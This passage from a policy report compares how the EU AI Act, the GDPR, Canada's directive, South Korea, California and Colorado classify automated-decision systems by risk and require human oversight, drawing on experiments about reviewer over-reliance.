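Human involvement may also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together* argues that oversight relates to fairness in several ways, not only by correcting bias, and also discusses accountability and empathy. A refused applicant may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can understand them and take responsibility for the decision, even if the outcome stays the same. This is a strong argument for letting people contest decisions, but a much weaker one for having a reviewer whom the applicant never meets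 spend 20 seconds on the file.

Green's second objection is harder to answer because better reviews do not remove the temptation to use a reviewer as an excuse. It applies most clearly to the European threshold, where a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the special rules. It also applies to Hong Kong's scale if an organisation accepts a high-risk system partly because a human reviews its outputs, without testing whether that review works. But part of Green's remedy fits easily into existing assessments, because the EDPB's draft template already includes a request for evidence that a protective measure works.

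### Changes that have improved reviews in tests

Some experimental evidence supports asking reviewers to make a judgement before they see the system's output, but reviewers may dislike working this way. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting AI advice about the nutritional content of meals, including having them decide before seeing the advice. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, so an employer that chose a design by staff preference might well choose a less effective one.

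Fogliato and colleagues studied the same idea with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The study was small, but it suggests that judging first can make people more attached to their own view as well as less swayed by the system's. This would probably help a loan officer who tends to approve whatever the system recommends, but it could have made things worse for the JRC's professionals, who already ignored much of the good advice.

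Prompting people to reflect may avoid some of this problem. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The improvement in accuracy is more important, because a reviewer can reduce over-reliance simply by rejecting everything. *First Impressions* also cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that showing a system's confidence can help people adjust their trust in it when they estimate house prices. This gives some support to the EDPS's advice to show reviewers confidence scores, as long as the scores are reliable.

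The evidence for bias training is weaker. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they chose candidates. These participants were up to about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant, so an employer should not count on the effect.

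Changing the system can also reduce bias more than asking people to correct its outputs. In the JRC experiment, removing gender and nationality from the model reduced gender bias in the final choices, although the lending model's measured accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. Reviewers also brought their own biases to decisions made with the fair system, so an employer would still need to check the final decisions as well as the recommendations.

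A lender could test whether its officers catch more errors when they judge a file before seeing the score. If officers who see the score immediately correct 50% of wrongful refusals and those who judge first correct 60%, the lender would need about 385 wrongful refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 4% of proposed refusals are wrong and officers review 120 a day, collecting all 770 would take around 160 working days, and the lender would still have to find out which refusals were wrong. Using about 770 invented files with known errors would be much faster. The lender should also include files where the refusal is correct, to see whether officers who judge first overturn more of those too.

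## How the EU AI Act's risk tiers compare

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can avoid the special rules for automated decisions by involving a person meaningfully, so it has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. The EU AI Act, a binding law in force since 1 August 2024, largely removes that reason because it classifies an AI system mainly by its purpose, whether or not anyone reviews its outputs.

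Fazlioglu (2026) explains in *EU AI Act* that the AI Act and the GDPR are both based on risk, but the AI Act regulates product safety with some concern for individual rights, while the GDPR protects rights directly. Most of the AI Act's duties therefore fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it. Other duties fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If a lender buys its credit model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

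### The four tiers

Lawyers usually divide the Act's rules into four tiers. The dates in the table reflect Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons; sexual images of identifiable people without their consent | A ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the sexual images |
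| High-risk systems | Credit scoring, recruitment, safety components of some products | Duties on design, documentation, human oversight and use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Customer chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, or labelling the content | 2 August 2026, with some exceptions until 2 December 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters, tools for booking office desks | Few specific duties | – |

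The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants may be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is a machine. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind many chatbots, are separate from these tiers.

The Act's tiers do not match the Hong Kong government's, which place recruitment tools one level lower.

### Two routes to a high-risk classification

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples for each route. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not published it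 by early December, so the draft's examples are still provisional.

Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess the product before the company can sell it. These laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances, among other things.

One of the European Commission's examples is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire, even though efficiency is not a safety function. AI that adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component if its failure would only leave the family cold or increase their bills.

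The July amendment narrowed this route. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a function that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk. The gas example should still hold, since carbon monoxide is plainly such a risk. The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the full high-risk rules apply directly, so the May draft is partly out of date on machinery.

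The second route to high-risk status, in Article 6(2), is through Annex III, which lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only some uses in each area are listed. The employment entry, for example, includes software that ranks job applicants but not desk-booking software.

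Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on the provider's intended purpose, including what the provider writes in instructions, contracts and advertisements. The European Commission does not accept terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if the provider's advertising promotes them. A deployer that changes a system's purpose can also become responsible as a provider. For example, an employer that turned a general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants could take on the provider's duties along with its own.

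### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some systems on the Annex III list hardly influence a decision. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
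- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking, and does not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that sorts visa documents into folders for identity papers and travel plans can be exempt, but one that labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a procedural task. A tool that recommends an outcome for a particular case goes beyond a preparatory task. A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that look harmless on their own, because the Commission assesses the parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision. The same applies to AI agents that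 work together.

A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, for example by using personal data to evaluate their reliability, health or performance, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. A system that scores loan applicants' credit is therefore not exempt, however small a part the score plays in the lender's decision.

The profiling rule also protects people other than those the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its usual recruitment decisions. The tool could meet the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. The system is therefore high-risk even though it doesn't profile applicants.

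A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without critical analysis. Lawmakers kept the duty but simplified it, according to the law firm Cooley. Before buying a tool, a deployer can therefore look up why the provider considers it exempt.

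### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July amendments, requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A credit model that issues refusals by itself would therefore need stronger oversight than one that advises an officer, although both are high-risk.

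The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

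The PCPD recommends similar abilities in Hong Kong, but the EU requires them by law. The five abilities don't include having enough time, so an officer with a good explanation of each score and a working override button may still have only two minutes per file. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias may not help much.

It is also unclear how a provider should prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that the override button exists, but finding out whether officers press it when they should would need an experiment, for example one with planted errors.

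Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium may lawfully use face recognition to find people banned by a court, and the system matches a visitor with someone on the ban list. Two trained staff members must each check the match before a steward turns the visitor away. One of them should preferably also check the visitor's identity document, so that they don't both rely on the same blurred photograph.

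The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is significant because a mistaken match in these fields can lead to an arrest. The rule also does not cover a passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph, because that verifies a claimed identity. If the gate also searched for the face in a police database, it would be performing remote identification.

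### What providers and deployers must do

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a credit model, the provider might build a screen that shows the loan officer which income figure the system used, and tell the lender to have someone check that figure against the payslip.

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The lender must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. When an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people it is using the system, even if an officer makes the final decision.

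Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a system on the list could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The assessment must describe the people the system could affect, the harm it could do to them, the planned human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

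A ride-hailing company that uses AI to deactivate drivers' accounts does not appear to belong to any of these groups, although losing an account can cost a driver their whole income. The company would probably still need a DPIA under the GDPR. Whether the AI Act requires an assessment is therefore a poor indication of which deployers can do the most harm.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards that companies need to show compliance.

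A loan applicant refused today can therefore rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not on Article 14 of the AI Act. The EDPB and EDPS accepted in January that some reasons for the delay might be partly objective, but they were concerned about its effect on fundamental rights.

Some systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a lender buys a credit model in November 2027 and keeps the same design, the high-risk rules might not apply to it for years. A competitor that buys a newly developed model in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. This difference has nothing to do with the risk to applicants, and the older model could easily be the worse one. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

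### How the two laws divide the work

The AI Act and data protection law classify different things. Under the Act, the provider classifies a system before selling it or putting it into service, and a market surveillance authority can challenge that classification. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for using the personal data judges whether a decision about someone falls under Article 22, and a data protection authority or court can disagree. A DPIA instead covers a planned use of personal data, and the organisation must keep the assessment up to date.

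The laws also lead to different kinds of human control. A high-risk classification does not generally require a person to examine every output. A lender could arguably comply with Article 14 by having a supervisor monitor automatic refusals, with the power to reverse them or stop the system. An applicant who is wrongly refused would need to rely on Article 22 to have a person review the case. Hong Kong's non-binding scale recommends more oversight here, with a human-in-the-loop.

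For individuals, the AI Act mainly adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, someone adversely affected by a significant decision based on the output of most Annex III systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when the decision was not solely automated, so it could help an applicant refused by an officer, though it does not oblige the officer to reconsider.

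The table below shows which special rules would apply once the high-risk rules take effect. The placements are illustrative, based on the Act, Article 22 and the Commission's draft. "Neither" means that neither the high-risk rules nor Article 22 would apply, but the rest of the GDPR still applies wherever the system uses personal data.

| Case (illustration) | High-risk under the AI Act? | Does Article 22 apply? | Covered by |
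|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores applicants for a mortgage, and software refuses those with low scores | Yes | Yes | Both |
| The same AI scores applicants, but an officer meaningfully reviews each case | Yes | Normally not | AI Act |
| A bank's AI detects suspected payment fraud and freezes the account automatically | No, if it only detects financial fraud | Yes, if the effect is significant | Article 22 |
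| AI flags possible benefit fraud, and a caseworker investigates and decides | Yes | Normally not | AI Act |
| AI rates drivers' behaviour and permanently deactivates accounts | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Simple software, without AI, deactivates every driver rated below 4.0 | No | Yes | Article 22 |
| A video platform recommends what to watch next | No | Usually not | Usually neither |
| AI controls combustion in a gas boiler and uses no personal data | Yes, if its failure is dangerous and the boiler needs an independent assessment | No | AI Act |
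| A private landlord's chatbot answers tenants' questions about benefits | Probably not | Usually not | Neither |

Whether a credit scoring system is high-risk can depend on the wording of a list. The European Commission considers a credit agency's scoring system high-risk even if another company uses the score to make the decision. Unlike in *SCHUFA*, it does not matter whether that company draws strongly on the score. The draft also treats telecommunications as an essential service, so a system that scores people for a €10-a-month phone contract would be high-risk.

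The Commission does not consider loans for leisure or travel essential. A credit model that automatically refuses someone a loan to visit a dying parent abroad could therefore fall outside the high-risk tier, but Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply. A system that only sets the interest rate is also outside the credit category, although a high enough rate can have the same effect as a refusal.

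Whether a fraud detection system is high-risk depends on who uses it. The Act's credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. According to the draft, this exception applies if fraud detection is the main purpose, even if the lender then uses the result to assess creditworthiness. A system that detects forged payslips could therefore determine who gets a loan without being high-risk. But under the draft, a system that flags suspicious benefit claims is high-risk, even though a person investigates each flag, because a flag can delay or stop payments.

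A benefits office and a bank could therefore buy very similar software and have different duties. The distinction is easier to defend for a brief check on a card payment than for a frozen account, because a customer who can't pay the rent for two weeks is in much the same position as a claimant whose benefit is late.

The draft treats permanent suspension of a platform worker's account as equivalent to dismissal, and says that long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects. In one example, an online tutoring platform suspends tutors for a month if their performance score stays below four out of five for three weeks, and deactivates them permanently if their ratings do not recover. The Commission considers this system high-risk.

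A short suspension for suspected fraud, like some of those in the Uber case, is less clear. The Commission separately treats monitoring workers' behaviour as high-risk, whether or not it affects their contracts. But it excludes systems that a company uses purely to protect its property and assets. A platform might claim this exception for software that detects inflated fares. The claim would be weak if the same software blocked drivers' accounts, because it would then also be used to manage the drivers.

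A simple cut-off for customer ratings may not count as AI under the AI Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such condition. Losing their income because of a fixed rule harms a driver as much as losing it because of a sophisticated model, so the GDPR offers better protection in this case.

Recommender systems are usually outside the high-risk tier because Annex III does not list them as such. A tool that chooses who sees a job advertisement could be high-risk, because the draft's recruitment category includes attracting candidates, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) notes. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to feeds with serious consequences, and the EDPB considers a DPIA likely to be mandatory when a very large platform identifies systemic risks, such as risks to users' privacy.

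### Why adding a reviewer does not change the tier

Suppose a software company sells the same credit model to two lenders. The first refuses applicants automatically. At the second, an officer compares each score with the applicant's payslips and sometimes disagrees with it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the first lender's refusals but normally not to the second's. Under the AI Act, the model is high-risk in both cases because its purpose is to assess people's creditworthiness.

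This makes sense because the software company has to classify the model before it knows how either lender will use it. If the officers' reviews determined the classification, the model could also move in and out of the high-risk tier without any change to the software, for example if the second lender dismissed half its officers. The careful officers also need the explanations and override functions that Article 14 requires. It would be odd if using them properly removed the provider's duty to supply them.

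The European Commission states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. In its example of a ride-hailing platform, an algorithm adjusts drivers' pay based on passenger ratings and how often drivers accept trips. People formally oversee the algorithm, but appeals rarely change anything. The system is high-risk, and would be even if appeals worked well.

Human involvement can still affect a system's risk tier indirectly, through the Article 6(3) exemption. The draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts a tool that translates benefit applications, because the translation is not decisive for eligibility.

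These exemptions depend on people following the instructions. A caseworker with 30 reports to read may rely on the summaries, and a patient could lose their treatment because a summary omits one symptom. A caseworker who doesn't speak the applicant's language cannot check the translation. If it turns "I cannot work" into "I do not work", the mistake may well determine the outcome of the claim.

The exemption also removes the duty to make the review effective. Once a provider exempts a summarising tool, Article 14 no longer requires the provider to help the caseworker notice omissions, and Article 26 no longer requires the benefits office to assign trained people to oversee it. The reasoning is circular, as it was with the lender's risk score. The benefits office can still avoid the problem by regularly comparing a sample of summaries with the full reports.

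### Fixed lists and individual assessments

The main advantage of a fixed list is that companies can use it before anything has gone wrong. A company developing software to score mortgage applicants can see from Annex III that it will need to provide for human oversight. It does not have to estimate how many people might lose a house, and a customer cannot pressure it to lower the estimate. Two competitors with the same product should reach the same answer.

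But the EDPB and EDPS acknowledge that a list of high-risk systems "can never be exhaustive" and that other systems can still harm people. For example, the Act's insurance category covers only life and health insurance, so an insurer that sold only car insurance could probably score drivers by their social media posts without falling into the high-risk tier. The Commission must review the Act's list every year, but it can add only uses that meet the Act's conditions. Until a use is added, the people it affects have to rely on other laws.

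The list can also include too much. Because the profiling rule blocks the exemption, a system that assesses people for a €300 loan is high-risk, just like one that assesses them for a mortgage. But the requirement for commensurate oversight lets the lender review the small loans more lightly.

An individual assessment can take account of how people use a system, such as when tenants ask a private landlord's repairs chatbot about housing benefit. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III does not cover this chatbot, because the category for benefit eligibility applies to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, and a private landlord answering questions on its own initiative is neither.

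The disadvantage is that different organisations may reach different conclusions. Two landlords using the same chatbot could disagree about how severe losing a benefit is, so their tenants could receive very different protection.

Even with lists, someone has to decide whether a loan is essential, a suspension is lengthy or a task is preparatory. But these questions are narrower than "how much harm could this do?", and an authority can check the answers more easily.

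The two methods work best together, and the GDPR already combines them in its rules on when an organisation needs a DPIA. An organisation could likewise treat every use in Annex III as needing close attention, then look for serious harms that the list misses. For the landlord, the chatbot's DPIA is the obvious place to do this. The list is the better starting point, because an organisation that starts with its own assessment may be tempted to argue that the list doesn't cover its use.

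### The joint guidelines on the two laws

The EDPB and the European Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* confirms that the Board is working on them with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI. The joint guidelines are separate from the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification.

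The joint guidelines are late. *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, then head of the EDPS, expected them in early 2026, with a public consultation to follow. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS promised them for later in the year. In June, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reported that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of 2026. No public draft had appeared by early December, so a final version this year looks very unlikely.

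Roccia reports that the guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They could allow an organisation to combine its DPIA and fundamental rights assessment in one document. This would save a lender from describing the same applicants, risks and reviews twice. EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė said an organisation that needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a DPIA too, but not necessarily the other way round.

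It would also help if the guidelines explained whether the person who oversees a system under Article 14 can also provide human intervention under Article 22. Neither law appears to forbid it, and a small lender may have only one suitable officer. But an officer who oversaw the system and let its refusals go out may not be the best person to reconsider one of them.

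## How Canada, South Korea, California and Colorado set tiers

The EU's lawmakers decided in advance which uses of AI are high-risk. Canada's federal government instead has each department answer a questionnaire about its own system, and the score determines whether a person must make the final decision. South Korea, California and Colorado do not use scores. Most of their rules, like Article 22 of the GDPR, depend on how important a decision is and how much of it the software made.

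### What Canada's directive covers

Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019. Federal departments must follow the directive, although it is not a statute. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, can use the Financial Administration Act against departments that don't comply.

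The directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or an assessment related to one. An administrative decision, such as refusing a work permit, affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid it by adding a reviewer, just as a provider can't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk tier that way.

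Private companies are outside the directive, as are systems still in testing. It also excludes agents of Parliament, among them the federal Privacy Commissioner.

### The questionnaire and its score

Before putting a system into use, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

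| Area | What the department describes | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision and the service it belongs to | 1 | 8 |
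| Impact | Effects on rights, health and finances, their duration and reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Use of personal information, security classification, measures against bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total for risk | | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, when, and what concerns they raised | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, ways to challenge a decision, privacy | 37 | 67 |
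| Total for mitigation | | 41 | 77 |

The risk answers produce a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

The impact questions contribute at most 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which puts it in only the second of four levels. No real system would score zero in every other area, but the example shows that adding up different kinds of risk can hide a severe effect on people, as averaging did with the landlord's chatbot.

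The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never examined how its system affects people with disabilities could therefore get a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem. It would be safer to treat an unknown answer as high risk until someone has investigated. The Secretariat does recommend using a team with different kinds of expertise, which should leave fewer answers unknown.

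### From four levels to two rules on human involvement

The department divides its final score by 169 to find the impact level. The score ranges in the table are current, but the requirements for decisions and training come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system, without direct human involvement | None |
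| II, moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system, without direct human involvement | Documentation on the system |
| III, high | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person, with specific points for human intervention along the way | Documentation and courses |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person, with specific points for human intervention along the way | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |

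The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists transparency, senior-level accountability, and testing and monitoring among the main improvements. The Secretariat's 2026 page on the questionnaire still describes human involvement as increasing with the impact level.

The four levels have only two rules on who decides, and the rule changes between Levels II and III. Levels III and IV differ in other safeguards. For example, a Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board.

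Suppose a department wants a system to decide whether people keep a disability benefit. The raw score is 90, which is 53% of 169, so the system is at Level III and a person must make each final decision. The department has 61 mitigation points, then consults one more group and gains a 62nd, which qualifies it for the deduction. The deduction reduces the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, so software may now stop someone's benefit without direct human involvement.

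The deduction can have this effect for raw scores between roughly 87 and 99. Some credit for good data and thorough consultation is reasonable because they make mistakes less likely, but they don't reduce the harm to a person who wrongly loses the benefit. Departments also answer mitigation questions about how people can challenge a decision, so a good appeals process could help remove the human decision-maker from the original decision, which would leave claimants who never appeal worse off.

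The Secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at a level does not change the level, so a department can't argue that its Level III system has become Level II because an officer now makes the decisions. To change the level, the department would have to complete a new assessment with updated information about the project.

Departments complete the assessment when they start designing a system and again before they begin using it. They must also update it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, systems that affect many clients, and systems used where conditions change quickly.

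### How departments have applied the levels

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses automated tools for work permit extensions and for the work permits it gives to recent graduates. IRCC (2023) assessed these tools under an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, giving them a raw score of 52 out of 126 and a mitigation score of 35 out of 46. The raw score was 41% of the maximum, which put the tools at Level II. The mitigation score was 76% of the maximum. Two more mitigation points would have earned a deduction, but the tools would have stayed at Level II.

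IRCC could have let software make the decisions at this level, but it has officers make them. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* explains that the tools identify routine applications and can determine that an applicant is eligible. An officer then checks whether the applicant remains admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. If the tools do not approve an applicant's eligibility, an officer still can.

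An applicant is therefore safe from a purely automatic refusal. It is less clear whether anyone reviews the tools' output. In routine cases the officer assesses admissibility, and IRCC does not mention a second check of eligibility. Officers who know the tools did not approve an application might also read it more sceptically, even if the tools only found it unusual.

Only two of the automated decision tools in the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* give final approval to some applications. One is for electronic travel authorisations and the other is for a temporary programme for people from Ukraine. The travel authorisation system has no impact assessment because Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada developed it before assessments were required. Tools that only assign applications to officers do not need an assessment because they neither make nor recommend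 a decision.

In 2024, a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, scored 30 points, or 24% of the old maximum, which put it at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, so here too, people who never ask are less likely to have a person look at their file.

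Passports follow the same pattern as work permits. The assessment of the passport tool found little to no impact, and officers still decide on refusals, first-time applications and children's applications, according to the Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*. In these examples, departments automate approvals and leave refusals to people, even where the impact score does not require human review. This protects applicants from automatic refusals but has the usual weakness of reviewing only adverse outcomes.

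### South Korea's right to object

South Korea regulates automated decisions through two laws. The older is the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), the country's general data protection law. Lawmakers added rules on automated decisions to PIPA in 2023, and the government's decree detailing those rules took effect in March 2024.

The rules apply only to fully automated decisions. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, describes these as final decisions that a system makes without substantive human intervention. People can ask for an explanation or a review of any such decision that affects their rights or obligations, and can also refuse to accept it if the effect is significant.

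The organisation must then take a step such as withdrawing the person from automated decision-making, reprocessing the data with human involvement or explaining the decision, according to Legal 500, a legal directory. It must also disclose its criteria and procedures for automated decisions somewhere people can easily find them.

According to the translation in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, the right to refuse in Korea's Article 37-2 does not apply when the organisation's legal ground for using the data is consent, a legal requirement or a contract with the person. The person can still ask for an explanation. The GDPR has similar exceptions for consent and contracts, but under those the person keeps the right to human intervention. Korea also has no general prohibition on automated decisions, so an organisation can automate a decision and wait for people to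 object.

Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* explains that Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act takes precedence over PIPA when a company evaluates someone's credit by computer without involving its employees. The article's provisions are similar to PIPA's but not identical.

### South Korea's high-impact systems

The newer law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period, according to Chung (2026). It regulates AI systems instead of individual decisions, and its main category for systems that can harm people is "high-impact" AI.

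South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists the areas that can make a system high-impact. They include school assessment and public bodies' decisions about whether people qualify for services, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The government can add other areas by decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples.

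Companies that develop such a system or use it to provide services must set up a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. Cooley (2026) lists their other duties, which include planning how to protect users, keeping records of safety measures, and giving a meaningful explanation of the system's results and main criteria. They must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights before building the AI into a product or service.

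The Act has only one high-impact level, which covers both loan screening and school assessment. Its separate category for "high-performance" AI is based on the computing used to train a model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A very large model used to translate memos could therefore meet the threshold, while a small credit model that prevents someone from buying a house would not.

As under the EU AI Act, the oversight duty does not require a person to examine each case, so an applicant who wanted someone to read the file would still have to rely on the rules on automated decisions.

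### California's definition of human involvement

In September 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) announced final, binding regulations on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The law firm Skadden (2025) gives 1 April 2027, but the agency's own announcement is more authoritative.

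Significant decisions concern finances, housing, education, employment or health care. Earlier drafts also covered advertising, but the final regulations don't. This list is easier to apply than the European test, but it doesn't protect people in debt who keep seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

The technology must process personal information and "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces a human if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

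- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

These conditions resemble the UK regulator's draft criteria but are part of a binding definition. An officer who confirms a refusal after 20 seconds would fail the second condition, and one who studies the score carefully but never opens the payslip probably would too. The conditions do not mention time or pressure from managers.

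A tool falls outside the definition if its reviewer meets the conditions, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* points out. California's rules therefore give businesses the same incentive as Article 22 does to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

Where the rules apply, people have a right to opt out of the automated decision and to learn how the business used the technology. But a business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer, according to DLA Piper (2026). This choice affects when a person reviews the case. People opt out before the decision, without knowing whether the software would have approved them. They appeal afterwards, when they know the result but may already have lost the flat or the job.

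### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have regulated "high-risk" systems similarly to the EU AI Act. Lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

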